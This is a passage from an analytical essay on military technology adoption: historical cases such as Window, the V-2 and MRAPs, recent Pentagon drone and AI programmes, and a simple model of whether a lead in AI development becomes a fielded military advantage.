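The immediate effect was large. O'Dell, in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*, compares the 1.5 per cent of aircraft lost that night with 7.2 per cent in a raid on Hamburg in similar weather a year earlier. The attacks killed tens of thousands of people in the city, but British losses rose to 2.2, 3.6 and 4.1 per cent in the next three raids on Hamburg, all within ten days. German controllers had stopped trying to guide each fighter to one bomber. Instead, they broadcast a running commentary on the whole formation, and the clouds of Window helped to show where it was. In mid-August, the British lost 7 per cent of their aircraft in a raid on the rocket-testing site at Peenemünde.

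The delay probably led to fewer deaths than British commanders believed. Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, calculated that using Window from April 1943 might have saved 230 bombers and their crews by mid-July. He assumed it would keep preventing about a third of losses. In major raids on Germany, Bomber Command lost 4.7 per cent of its aircraft in the months before the Hamburg attacks and 4.1 per cent from then until mid-November, a fall of about an eighth. Many of the later targets were further away, so losses might have risen without Window, but the Germans would also have started adapting earlier if Britain had used it in April.

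Churchill judged in *The Hinge of Fate* that Britain released Window "at about the right time". A surprise that works for only a few weeks is most useful when there are many bombers to protect, and the British used part of the wait to make their own radar harder to jam. Secrecy also kept Germany unprepared, because Göring, alarmed by Germany's own version, had banned even research into countermeasures. These are good reasons for waiting in 1942, when Bomber Command was smaller, but they are much less convincing for the spring of 1943, when it was attacking the Ruhr in strength and Germany had few bombers left to retaliate with.

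### German rockets and jets

Germany's V-2 rocket and Me 262 jet fighter are standard examples of weapons that came too late. The V-2 made its first successful flight in October 1942 and struck London in September 1944. The Me 262 first flew on jet power in July 1942 and entered combat in the summer of 1944. Each took about two years to reach combat, roughly as long as British centimetric radar took to reach night fighters. That was fast for such new technology, but by 1944 Germany was already losing the war.

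The V-2 also did little for its cost. Germany fired about 3,000 of them, each with a warhead of about a tonne. In the first Hamburg raid of July 1943, British bombers dropped roughly 2,300 tonnes of bombs in one night, and most of the aircraft returned to fly again. No defence could stop a V-2 in flight, but it was too inaccurate to hit a particular factory or port. The rockets killed thousands of civilians, and thousands of concentration-camp prisoners died making them.

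Spending on the rocket may also have slowed other weapons. Josef Kammhuber, who had commanded Germany's night fighters, said after the war that Window came at exactly the right moment for Britain. According to Weapons and Warfare, a popular history website, he reasoned that German industry could probably have built many radar sets resistant to Window if it had appeared earlier, but by July 1943 the V-2 and other programmes had taken up almost all the capacity for making electronics. Kammhuber had a reason to blame industry for his own force's defeat, and German engineers did produce a resistant radar that most night fighters carried by early 1944. His account could plausibly explain a delay of some months, but it is not enough to measure one.

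### Mine-resistant vehicles in Iraq

In February 2005, US Marines in Iraq made an urgent request for nearly 1,200 mine-resistant vehicles, known as MRAPs. These are heavy trucks with V-shaped hulls that deflect blasts from below. South African forces had already been using similar vehicles since the 1970s.

The Marine Corps bought more than 2,900 armoured Humvees instead. Its commandant decided in June 2005 to replace all Humvees in Iraq with this model, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008). Officials treated this decision as the answer to the request, which they stopped processing in August. Stars and Stripes (2008), a newspaper for the American forces, quotes the inspector general's finding that the Humvees did not adequately protect Marines from bombs under the vehicle, which were becoming more common.

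The Marine Corps argued that no company could supply so many heavily armoured vehicles quickly, and that the Humvee had met the troops' needs until insurgents began using more powerful bombs, the Arizona Daily Star reported. Both claims may have been partly true, but neither justifies closing the request, since the Corps could have ordered a small number of MRAPs while manufacturers expanded. An internal study by a civilian Marine Corps official gives another explanation, according to the Lawrence Journal-World. MRAPs could cost up to $1 million each, and officials at home saw them as a financial threat to programmes they were already planning. The study blamed "gross mismanagement" for a delay of more than two years and for hundreds of deaths and injuries.

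In May 2007, 27 months after the Marines' request, Secretary of Defense Robert Gates made MRAPs the Pentagon's highest-priority purchase, and thousands reached Iraq over the next year or so. These fast deliveries suggest that factory capacity was not the main obstacle, though companies could expand production in 2007 only because Gates was offering large orders. The same orders in 2005 might have taken longer to fill, but they would probably have put some MRAPs in Iraq well before 2007.

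The delay had also begun before the war. The inspector general found that the Pentagon knew about the threat from mines before 2003 but had neither set a requirement for such vehicles nor funded them, according to a summary by POGO, an American watchdog group.

American purchasing offices kept their peacetime habits during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan when buying intelligence software as well as MRAPs. According to the Diplomatic Courier, the Army favoured its own long-running software system over a commercial product from Palantir. Insurgents killed soldiers every week, but they did not threaten the budget or survival of the offices that bought the soldiers' equipment.

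### Western guided weapons in Ukraine

Some Western equipment reached Ukraine quickly but then stopped working well. The clearest published figures are for Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by GPS. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that the shell was about 70 per cent effective when it first reached Ukraine, but 6 per cent effective six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. If effectiveness means the share of shells that hit, gunners went from needing about 1.4 shells per hit to about 17.

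One expert's summary of one shell doesn't show how other Western weapons performed, or how much the type of target and the crews' experience contributed to the fall. But the mechanism is well understood. Satellite signals are faint by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby jammer can easily drown them out.

Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, argues that Western procurement prepares poorly for enemy countermeasures because programmes judge a weapon largely on tests that cannot reproduce them. By contrast, he writes, the makers of Russia's Lancet, a drone that circles before diving on its target, respond to operators' complaints within weeks. Russia claims that 77.7 per cent of Lancets hit, though it has an interest in reporting a high figure. Lancets are much cheaper than the guns and radars they attack, so Russia can tolerate more failures than a Western ministry might.

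The people who could change the design of foreign weapons did not always share Ukraine's urgency. Ukrainian units can alter a drone in their own workshops, but only the manufacturer can redesign a guided shell, and that manufacturer may answer to a government at peace. Some companies have reduced this problem. German contractors, for example, now send software updates to equipment in Ukraine in response to reports from combat.

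### When a new weapon makes an army worse

Fielding something quickly is also a failure if the army would have fought better without it. Kuo (2022) argues in *Dangerous Changes* that this is most likely when a country has taken on more military commitments than it has the resources to meet. Its armed forces then adopt a new way of fighting, and cut older skills to make room for it, before they have good evidence that the new way works. If he is right, then in war the new force should fail at its task when it fights alone, the enemy should exploit the missing skills, and the army should have to relearn them.

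Kuo tests this on British tanks in the North African desert in 1941 and 1942. Between the world wars, Germany had built armoured forces that combined tanks with infantry, artillery and anti-tank guns, while Britain had formed armoured brigades made up almost entirely of tanks and expected them to fight with little help. In the desert, British tanks repeatedly charged German anti-tank guns without the artillery and infantry that could have dealt with those guns. By the Battle of El Alamein in October 1942, the British were again relying heavily on artillery and infantry.

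All three predictions fit, and the comparison with Germany helps because both armies had adopted new armoured tactics and fought on the same ground. But Britain also had unreliable tanks, frequent changes of commander and a long supply line, so its defeats do not show how much its tank doctrine mattered. Kuo reasonably describes the case as a test of whether his theory is plausible. The case also gives another estimate of how slowly an army can learn, since the British needed about a year and a half of fighting the Germans in the desert to correct a peacetime mistake.

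The Mark 14's exploder is a smaller example of the same danger. The Navy had replaced a simple contact device with a complicated magnetic one that it had barely tested, and in 1943 its admirals asked for something simple. Russia may have repeated the mistake with its separate drone service, if critics are right that the new service took drones from brigades that still needed them.

### What the successes had that the failures lacked

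Five conditions seem to separate the wartime successes from these failures. This table applies them to one success, the proximity fuze, and three of the cases above. The entries are judgements rather than measurements.

| Case | Honest feedback | Danger felt by those with the money | Spare factories | Technology nearly ready | Time left in the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity fuze | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
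| Mark 14 repairs | No | Yes | Few | Yes | Yes |
| V-2 rocket | Unclear | Yes | No | No | No |
| MRAPs | Yes | Not until 2007 | Disputed | Yes | Yes |

The failures lacked different conditions, so no single condition seems to be enough. But the list has more conditions than cases, and the outcomes were known before anyone drew it up, so it is a reasonable guide to what to look for but a weak basis for predicting what will happen in the next war. Window does not fit the table well, because fear of imitation would have delayed it even if all five conditions had been met.

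The evidence is strongest for the importance of honest feedback, because the Mark 14 torpedo's faults persisted through heavy fighting until simple tests led to fixes within weeks. However, much of this account comes from submariners who had won the argument over the faults. Feedback also needs someone with the authority to act on it. The Marines in Iraq described their problem clearly and still waited more than two years.

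MRAPs are the best evidence that war speeds up fielding only when the officials who control funding feel threatened themselves. Ruzic similarly argues that Ukraine's speed depends on a threat to the country's existence and that countries at peace cannot reproduce it. Even under that threat, Ukrainian officials took nine months to certify a mobile repair workshop. The argument is also partly circular, because it is difficult to measure how threatened officials feel except by how fast they act.

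There is less evidence that spare industrial capacity helps. American torpedoes offer a rough comparison. Westinghouse fielded the electric Mark 18, while the Navy's crowded torpedo station had to set the hydrogen peroxide torpedo aside. But Westinghouse also had a German weapon to copy, so it is unclear whether free factories or mature technology made the difference. Ukraine's arms factories are partly idle, so spare capacity is not enough on its own.

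Rushed expansion can also lower quality. When cadmium ran short, a new American factory plated the insides of its destroyer torpedoes with zinc, which corroded and clogged them. According to *Torpedoes*, the Navy had to recall them late in the war. It had bought about 11,000 torpedoes of this type, and almost 9,000 were still in storage when Japan surrendered.

It is hard to test whether a technology must be nearly ready for war to speed it up, because governments tend to drop the projects that are furthest from ready. The atomic bomb is an important exception. With enormous funding, it went from an experimental reactor to a working weapon in less than three years. Germany also fielded a very new technology during the war, the V-2, but gained little from it.

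The length of the war matters because, as Rosen argues, finding out what works can take most of the time available. Its effect is hard to isolate, since a country that fields good weapons quickly may end the war sooner. But the difference in time was large. American submarines had about 22 months to use a reliable Mark 14 torpedo before Japan surrendered, while Germany had less than a year to learn how to use its jets.

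## Can a military reach wartime speed before a war?

A military can approve, fund and order new equipment at close to wartime speed before a war begins. Production, training and tactics are harder to speed up, and a country at peace can't learn what works by fighting an enemy. Recent American attempts mostly fit this pattern, although one AI platform for office work spread through the Pentagon within months.

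### Four kinds of emergency

Different emergencies put different pressures on a defence ministry. A war for survival, such as Ukraine's, brings money, waived rules, evidence from combat and a willingness to accept failures. In a distant war, the troops see the problems, but officials at home may keep their peacetime habits, as American officials did when Marines in Iraq asked for mine-resistant vehicles. A country can also move faster to support someone else's war. British drone deliveries to Ukraine rose from 10,000 in 2024 to 100,000 in 2025, according to Ruzic.

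A short crisis can release funding within days but leaves little time to build anything. During the Falklands War of 1982, British engineers fitted an existing radar to two helicopters so that the fleet could detect low-flying aircraft. The work took only about 11 weeks, but the war lasted 74 days and the helicopters arrived after it ended.

A long rivalry leaves time to build factories and train people, but officials have less reason to hurry and must guess what will work. Britain used such a period well in the 1930s, when fear of German bombers led it to build Chain Home. This table compares the four situations, and its entries are judgements.

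| Situation | Fast money and approval | Evidence from combat | Time to build and train |
|---|---|---|---|
| War for survival | Yes | Yes | Only if the war lasts |
| Distant war | If senior officials step in | Yes, but it may not reach those officials | Usually |
| Short crisis | Yes | Little | No |
| Long rivalry | Sometimes | Only from other countries' wars | Yes |

### Buying for an urgent need

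Armed forces at war often use rapid acquisition, a set of procedures for buying urgent items. In the American version, a commander reports an urgent operational need, meaning a gap that could lead to deaths or a failed mission. The Pentagon's Joint Staff checks the request and assigns it to one of the services. That service usually buys or adapts an existing product, often with money moved from other accounts. The procedure is meant for equipment that a service can field within two years, and simple items can arrive in months.

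The service saves much of the time by choosing equipment that already exists. It also tests the equipment less, looking mainly for dangerous faults, and tells the troops about any limitations. It decides later whether to discard the equipment, keep it for the current operation or start a regular programme.

These shortcuts make the equipment harder to use and maintain. If all the new vehicles go straight to the war, soldiers at home have none to train on. A service that buys 200 vehicles and keeps 20 for training and 20 as replacements can send only 160 to the front, so commanders are tempted to keep none back. A service in a hurry also has less time to check whether the vehicles work with its radios and jammers or fit in its transport aircraft.

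Spare parts become a problem when a force buys several models at once. Suppose a base has five types of vehicle, and an average of four engines of each type fail every month. To be reasonably safe against a bad month, the base stocks the average plus twice its square root, which is eight engines for each type, or 40 in total. If all the vehicles used the same engine, the base would expect 20 failures a month and need only about 29 spares, because a bad month for one group of vehicles would often coincide with a good month for another. Ukraine has the same problem with its many incompatible drones.

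### Replicator

The Pentagon tried to buy at wartime speed before a war through its Replicator programme, with China in mind. In August 2023, it announced that it would field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within two years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025), the Pentagon asked to move $300 million from other uses to the programme, obtained another $200 million for 2024 and requested $500 million for 2025.

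The programme missed its target. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that its former director, T. S. Allen, said his team had supplied "hundreds of drones" by the time he left in the summer of 2025, with thousands more on contract. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025). If the promised "thousands" meant at least 2,000, the Pentagon had fielded less than half of them. Delivering hundreds of drones in two years was still fast by Pentagon standards, although some models, such as the Switchblade 600, were already on the market.

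In October 2023 the military analyst Bill Greenwalt told Congress that the Pentagon's acquisition system could meet Replicator's schedule only in very limited circumstances. Replicator did miss its schedule, but the reported causes were at least as much technical as bureaucratic, and faster approvals would not have solved the technical problems. Responsible Statecraft, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some drones were unreliable, too expensive or too slow to make, and that others were unfinished or only concepts when the Pentagon selected them. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could control large numbers of different drones.

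The second part of the programme, which bought defences against small drones, started slowly and then sped up. The Pentagon announced it in September 2024 but did not announce a first purchase until 11 January 2026, more than 15 months later (Congressional Research Service, 2026). By early November 2026, the task force that had taken over this work had delivered more than 24,000 counter-drone systems to American forces in the Middle East. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) puts the cost at about $782 million, including over 1,300 attack drones and more than 100 uncrewed boats and submarines. The average across all of these is about $31,000 per system, so most were probably small devices.

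The war with Iran began seven weeks after the first purchase and probably explains part of the increase. But the Pentagon had reorganised the work before the war, and Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had already sent a squadron of attack drones to the region by December 2025. The figures come from a Pentagon press release, and they count deliveries, not how many units could use the equipment well.

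### A drone for every squad

In July 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered that every squad have cheap, expendable drones by the end of 2026, with priority for units in the Indo-Pacific. The Department of Defense memorandum containing the order, *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), also cancelled earlier rules on buying and operating drones. All major training events were to include drones by 2027, and Hegseth wanted the United States to dominate in small drones by the end of that year, according to DefenseScoop.

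The Marine Corps had set a similar goal almost a decade earlier, when its commandant wanted a quadcopter for every squad. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, told The Cipher Brief that some infantry units still had none. She blamed the small American drone industry and the military's reluctance to let ordinary troops experiment. She said American firms then made only 5,000 to 6,000 drones a month, while China produced 80 to 90 per cent of the world's drones.

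To carry out Hegseth's order, the Pentagon created the Drone Dominance Program, which aims to buy more than 200,000 drones by 2027. Companies compete in trials called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly the drones, and the Pentagon buys from the best performers. At the production rate Grieco gave, American industry would need about three years to build 200,000 drones, roughly the number the Ukrainian army used in a month in 2025.

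The trials have been quick. The first ended in March 2026 and led to orders for about 30,000 drones. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that only 24 per cent of drones in that trial reached 10 kilometres. In the second, held about six months later, all 11 models in the long-distance test reached 15 kilometres. The two groups of drones may not be comparable, but repeated competition seems to have given companies a clear target and a reason to improve. After the second trial, the Pentagon planned to buy another 60,000 drones.

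Deliveries have been slower. *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II* (Edwards, 2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon had accepted its first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more drones to the services. In August, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reported that the winning companies were short of parts. The two trials account for about 90,000 drones, leaving over 110,000 for two more trials due in 2027. The last trial may not finish until the autumn, so many of those drones will probably be delivered late even if they are ordered on time.

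Congress helped speed up the ordering. Owen West, who leads the programme, told senators that new legislation and extra funding were letting the Pentagon move faster. Politicians can therefore provide money quickly during a long rivalry if they choose to. Developing suppliers of motors and batteries takes longer, especially when the buyer wants to avoid Chinese parts.

### The Pentagon's AI strategy

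On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025 (Department of War, 2026). He told staff to approach "risk tradeoffs" and other subjective questions "as if we were at war". A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive internal rules on matters such as testing, contracting and permission to connect software to military networks. It cannot waive laws, so it cannot abolish annual budgets or the operational tests that Congress requires for major weapons.

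The strategy contains unusually short deadlines. The calendar dates in this table count from the day Hegseth signed it.

| Deadline | Order |
|---|---|
| Within 7 days | Offices that refuse a data request from the Pentagon's AI office must justify the refusal |
| 8 February | Services hand over catalogues of their data and name officers to lead AI integration |
| 10 March | Services submit plans for hiring AI specialists |
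| 9 April | AI office sets benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models |
| 8 July | AI contracts include a clause permitting "any lawful use" |
| 9 July | Seven leading projects hold their first demonstrations |
| Continuing | Troops get the latest models within 30 days of public release |

The projects include AI agents to help plan campaigns, new ways of fighting with groups of drones, and GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff access to commercial models. By May 2026 the AI office had rolled out one of the seven, GenAI.mil, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). The Pentagon had launched it in December 2025, a month before the strategy, so the launch can't be credited to the strategy.

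About 80,000 people in the Pentagon were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the Pentagon's three million personnel had used its GenAI.mil platform, and about half a million were using it nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher figure from another official. By either count, the platform gained far more users in nine months than Ukraine's Delta had gained in nearly four years of full-scale war.

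This is strong evidence that a peacetime bureaucracy can field commercial software quickly when people use it much as civilians do. An office worker who asks a model to summarise a report needs no new doctrine. By contrast, Delta's users had to change how they shared information in combat, and the military had to connect the system to drones and weapons. User numbers for GenAI.mil are therefore weak evidence of how fast the Pentagon could adopt AI for fighting.

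Other parts of the strategy have moved more slowly. In September officials were still planning to bring the leading models to secret and top-secret networks. The head of the AI office, Cameron Stanley, was also worried about a shortage of computing capacity, which a Barrier Removal Board cannot fix by waiving requirements. The Pentagon signed contracts with the makers of Grok and ChatGPT in mid-2025 but did not add their models to GenAI.mil until 31 August 2026 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). That took more than a year, compared with the strategy's target of 30 days, although updating the models of a supplier already on the platform should be easier than adding a new supplier.

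An executive order of June 2026 could help the Pentagon meet that target. It called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before their release. Testing and security approval could then start before release. If military testers need 45 days to approve a model and start on the day of its release, they finish 15 days after the strategy's deadline. If they start 30 days earlier, they finish 15 days before the deadline. They can start early only if the government shares its access with them. Training staff and installing computers would take as long as before.

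Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This claim is more plausible for an office assistant than for software that recommends targets, and the strategy gives no evidence for it in either case. The strategy's push for speed also conflicts with its aim of competition between suppliers, because the clause on lawful use excludes companies that restrict military uses of their models, as Anthropic did.

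### COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 pandemic shows how quickly governments can field something new in a peacetime emergency. Chinese scientists released the virus's genome in January 2020. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine in March, trials with tens of thousands of people began in July, and British and American regulators authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in December, 11 months after the genome's release. The mumps vaccine, usually cited as the previous record, took about four years to develop in the 1960s.

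Governments and companies saved much of this time by overlapping the stages. Manufacturers made doses while trials were still running, and governments took on much of the financial risk by paying for development or ordering in advance. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, backed six vaccines of three types, much as OSRD had funded five routes to material for an atomic bomb. American regulators authorised two of the six by the end of 2020 and two more later, but never authorised the other two.

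Regulators still required large trials of Covid-19 vaccines, and the US Food and Drug Administration also wanted a median of two months of safety data after the final dose before it would authorise one. The trials produced clear results within months because the virus was spreading widely and enough volunteers caught it. Combat likewise provides evidence about weapons quickly. If the virus had been rare, the same trials would have taken much longer, whatever the budget.

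The speed also depended on years of earlier research, as it had in the wartime work on centimetric radar. Scientists had worked for about three decades on mRNA vaccines, which give cells instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus. Research on MERS, a related coronavirus, had shown how to stabilise the protein that the vaccine needed to imitate. Moderna could therefore design its vaccine within days of seeing the genome.

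Distribution was slower. American officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but by counts at the time only about 3 million had received a first dose. A year later, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Updating the vaccines was not much faster than developing them. The Omicron variant appeared in November 2021, and American regulators authorised boosters adapted to it nine months later, at the end of August 2022.

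Vaccine development is encouraging evidence for funding rival designs and building factories early, and it shows that a government can do both without dropping its most important tests. It is weaker evidence about weapons because patients need no training to receive a vaccine, whereas an army has to develop tactics for a new weapon, which can take longer than any other step.

### Building an army that keeps adapting

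*The Quick and the Dead*, a Hudson Institute report by Clark, Crone and Patt, argues that armies should prepare to keep changing their equipment during a war, because any single advantage will soon disappear. It calls this "Adaptation in Contact". Forces would collect data from encounters with an enemy, engineers would use it to change software, tactics or equipment, and the army would distribute the tested changes before the enemy could respond. The model is Ukraine's sea drones, whose crews and designers revised hulls, payloads and software after each engagement and forced Russia's fleet out of much of the Black Sea.

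A simple model shows what such a system could be worth. Suppose each change gives an advantage for *c* weeks before the enemy counters it, and the army then needs *u* weeks to field the next change. The army has an advantage for this share of the time:

*c*/(*c* + *u*)

If *c* is six weeks, an army that takes three years to respond has an advantage 4 per cent of the time. Cutting the response to six months raises this to 19 per cent, and cutting it to two weeks raises it to 75 per cent. Most of the benefit comes from the cut from six months to two weeks, which explains why the report calls for more than slightly faster procurement.

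According to Clark and colleagues, the Pentagon separates the people who fight from those who buy equipment, separates operations from intelligence, and budgets for needs it predicted years in advance. As a result, classification reviews add weeks, moving money adds months, and formal approvals add years. Clark and colleagues want permanent "digital rails" to remove these delays. Raw data from operations would go straight to engineers, changes would be tested in simulations, and updates would go out over secure networks within hours. Different missions would have their own systems so that the slowest would not delay the rest.

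A country at peace can build all of this, but it will have little data from real fighting to put into it. The Hudson report suggests making small, calibrated moves against a rival and studying the response. This could reveal how the rival's radar operators behave on an ordinary day, but it is much less likely to reveal the rival's best countermeasures, which any sensible military would save for a war. The rival might also mistake a test for the start of an attack. Exercises and data from allies at war are safer sources, but exercises involve no real enemy, and the allies' data comes from fighting a different one.

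Ruzic agrees that the American problem lies in institutions rather than technology, and argues that the Pentagon could make five reforms without new laws or larger budgets. He wants permanent agreements to test equipment with allies at war, permanent fast-track programmes, and contracts that pay for results in combat. Large programmes would set aside 1 to 2 per cent of their budgets for research on problems found in these tests, and managers would report the cost of each "effect", such as a target destroyed.

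To illustrate cost per effect, Ruzic compares a $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets, at $300,000 each, with a $30,000 weapon that destroys one. The cheap weapon costs a tenth as much per target. His calculation leaves out the Reaper's missiles and crew, which understates its cost, and its many hours of surveillance, which understates its usefulness. He also assumes that every cheap weapon hits. Cost per effect is a useful addition to accuracy and reliability, but a manager who pursued it alone would favour easy targets.

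Ruzic's evidence on institutions has a similar weakness. He cites Replicator as proof that the Pentagon can field systems in 18 to 24 months, but it missed its 24-month target, partly for technical reasons. He presents China as combining advanced technology with fast adoption, but acknowledges that he infers this from exercises and published doctrine. Institutions clearly cause some of the American delay, as the MRAP case showed, but he does not establish that they cause most of it.

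### How much testing to keep

Hegseth said in January that the Pentagon now regarded obstacles in testing and contracting as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He had already cut the independent testing office in May 2025, saying this would save $300 million a year and help deliver weapons faster. GAO found that the office oversaw 173 programmes in 2025, down from 265 in 2024. Its authorised civilian posts rose from 30 in June 2025 to 45 the following January, still about half as many as before the cut, by GAO's figures.

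The cut came soon after Congress had tried to strengthen the same office. In 2024 the office had received $10.6 million to oversee more fast-track programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some of its remaining staff told GAO they feared that the services would use the fast track to avoid tests. The office that oversees responsible use of AI was also understaffed, with only three of its ten posts filled by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Cutting reviewers without changing the law may delay some weapons if programmes have to wait for an understaffed office's advice.

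Testing can also save time. Suppose engineers need two weeks to build a software update and one week to test it. If they skip the test, a faulty update reaches the troops, who take six weeks to trace the fault before the engineers start again. If one in four updates is faulty, getting a working one takes four weeks on average with the test and about 4.7 without it. With these times, testing is faster whenever more than one update in six is faulty, even ignoring casualties. The US Navy's poorly tested Mark 14 torpedo is an extreme example of the delay that too little testing can cause.

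Some reforms speed up testing without weakening it. GAO has recommended involving testers when a programme is first planned, testing in repeated small rounds, and asking for users' opinions throughout. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five. The Gauntlets already work somewhat as GAO recommends, since soldiers fly the drones before the Pentagon places a large order and companies can correct faults before the next trial.

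Maximillian Bremer, a US Air Force colonel, suggested to The Cipher Brief that the effort put into reducing risk should depend on how long the equipment will last. An aircraft that will fly for 50 years justifies years of careful procurement, but a drone that will be obsolete in a year cannot wait five years for approval. This rule is sensible for most hardware but works less well for AI, because a model used for only a few months may advise thousands of people, and the same error could affect all of them. Software that recommends targets therefore needs thorough testing however often the military replaces it, which is a good reason to have more testers ready before a new model arrives.

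## Would a crisis remove the delays in military use of advanced AI?

A crisis would probably remove most of the delay for AI software that runs on computers the armed forces already own. It would remove less of the delay for AI that guides existing drones, and least for entirely new weapons, which still need factories, tests and trained crews. Even in wartime, the country that first builds the best AI could therefore be the second to use it in combat.

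### The slow-integration argument

Much of this debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a system that can do most valuable intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. Superintelligence would far exceed the best people. The slow-integration argument applies to both, and to today's models:

1. A new AI model gives a country a military advantage only after its armed forces have fielded it.
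2. Armed forces take years to field new technology.
3. The leading country is only months ahead of its rival in AI.
4. When lags last years and leads last months, the lags decide who fields a capability first.
5. A crisis would not shorten the lags enough to change this.
6. Being first to build advanced AI therefore brings little early military advantage, and countries have less reason to race.

Different writers defend different parts of this argument. Michael Horowitz, who worked on new military capabilities at the Pentagon under President Biden, defends the first premise. He told ChinaTalk that the history of military innovation shows that a technical breakthrough does not amount to government adoption. He worries that American companies will lead in AI while their government adopts it slowly, and that China may develop the technology later but benefit from it sooner. Jake Sullivan, who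 was Biden's national security adviser, expressed a similar worry about Pentagon bureaucracy on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold the second premise, but only for the civilian economy. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a method from the products people build with it, their early use of those products, and their later adaptation to the technology. A language model is an invention, while a code editor built on it is a product, and testing the model does not show whether the product is useful. Narayanan and Kapoor treat military AI as an exception with "unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis", so their work can't settle how fast armies will adopt it.

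Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, supplies the third and fourth premises. In an interview recorded in October 2025 for 80,000 Hours, he supposed that American laboratories were six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He said that lead "means nothing" if the US military is five or ten years behind the frontier in using AI. He calls the rivalry a competition to adopt AI. Academics use the term "arms race" only for unusually high defence spending driven by a rival. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) accepts that the United States and China meet other parts of the definition, such as having roughly comparable strength, but Bloomberg put AI at only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget. That estimate is now several years old and leaves out the private companies that build the leading models.

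Scharre's five to ten years also looks too long for some uses, since commercial AI models spread through the Pentagon's offices within months.

### Who fields it first

Suppose country A develops an AI capability *L* months before country B. If A's fielding lag is *a* months and B's is *b*, A's forces have the capability in month *a* and B's forces have it in month *L* + *b*. The difference is A's fielded lead:

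*F* = *L* + *b* − *a*

In this example, with invented numbers, A has the better laboratories and B has the quicker armed forces.

| | A's capability lead (months) | A's lag | B's lag | A's fielded lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 8 | 60 | 36 | −16 |
| Wartime | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |

A's laboratories are eight months ahead of B's, but in peacetime its forces are 16 months behind. In wartime its forces are two months ahead, even though B still fields equipment twice as fast, because war shrinks the difference between the two countries' fielding lags from 24 months to six, which is less than A's laboratory lead. If war sped up fielding by the same factor in both countries, that factor would have to be more than three (24 divided by 8) for A's forces to come out ahead.

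The formula also shows a gap in the slow-integration argument. If integration took both countries 60 months, A would still field the capability eight months before B. The long lag would delay A's advantage by five years but not remove it, so the fourth premise needs further support.

One reason this might be true is that the rival fields technology faster, as B does here. Another is chance. Suppose both countries expect a lag of 60 months, but the actual lags vary independently along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 months. A's eight-month lead then gives it about a 68 per cent chance of fielding the capability first, compared with 50 per cent if it had no lead. If the expected lag were 12 months with a standard deviation of two, A's chance would be over 99 per cent. The same lead is therefore a smaller advantage when fielding is slow and unpredictable.

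Long lags also give secrets time to spread. Scharre thinks American laboratories' lead is almost negligible for society as a whole because the technology spreads so quickly. If B copied A's model after two months instead of developing its own after eight, A's fielded lead would fall by six months in both rows of the table.

There is little evidence about which country takes less time to put advanced AI to military use. Scharre doubts the common claim that China will automate more readily because its leaders distrust their people. The Chinese officers he has spoken to are interested in AI but sceptical of it, and they want people to supervise it. But he thinks China's military might accept a higher failure rate, because it feels behind or because its leaders order it to. Horowitz and Jake Sullivan fear that China will adopt AI faster, but they base this on a judgement about institutions rather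 than on measurements.

### The wartime objection

The wartime objection to the fifth premise is that peacetime delays are a poor guide to a crisis, when governments would pay more, accept more risk and drop rules that slow them down.

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues that armed forces lack many of the constraints that slow civilian adoption of AI. A doctor who relies on an unproven AI tool may be liable if it harms a patient, and company executives answer to shareholders. A commander has more reason to try a new tool, because even a small advantage can matter in battle and the enemy may already have the tool. Taxpayers pay for failed projects, and many of the mistakes harm civilians near the fighting. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from examining many failures.

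The Pentagon's AI strategy tells officials to review the funding of exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate AI and autonomous capabilities", so a unit that waits to adopt them may lose funding. Ukraine's "Test in Ukraine" programme lets foreign companies try their weapons at the front and get results almost at once, without waiting months for test permits. Scott Sullivan points out that Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer the harm when those weapons fail.

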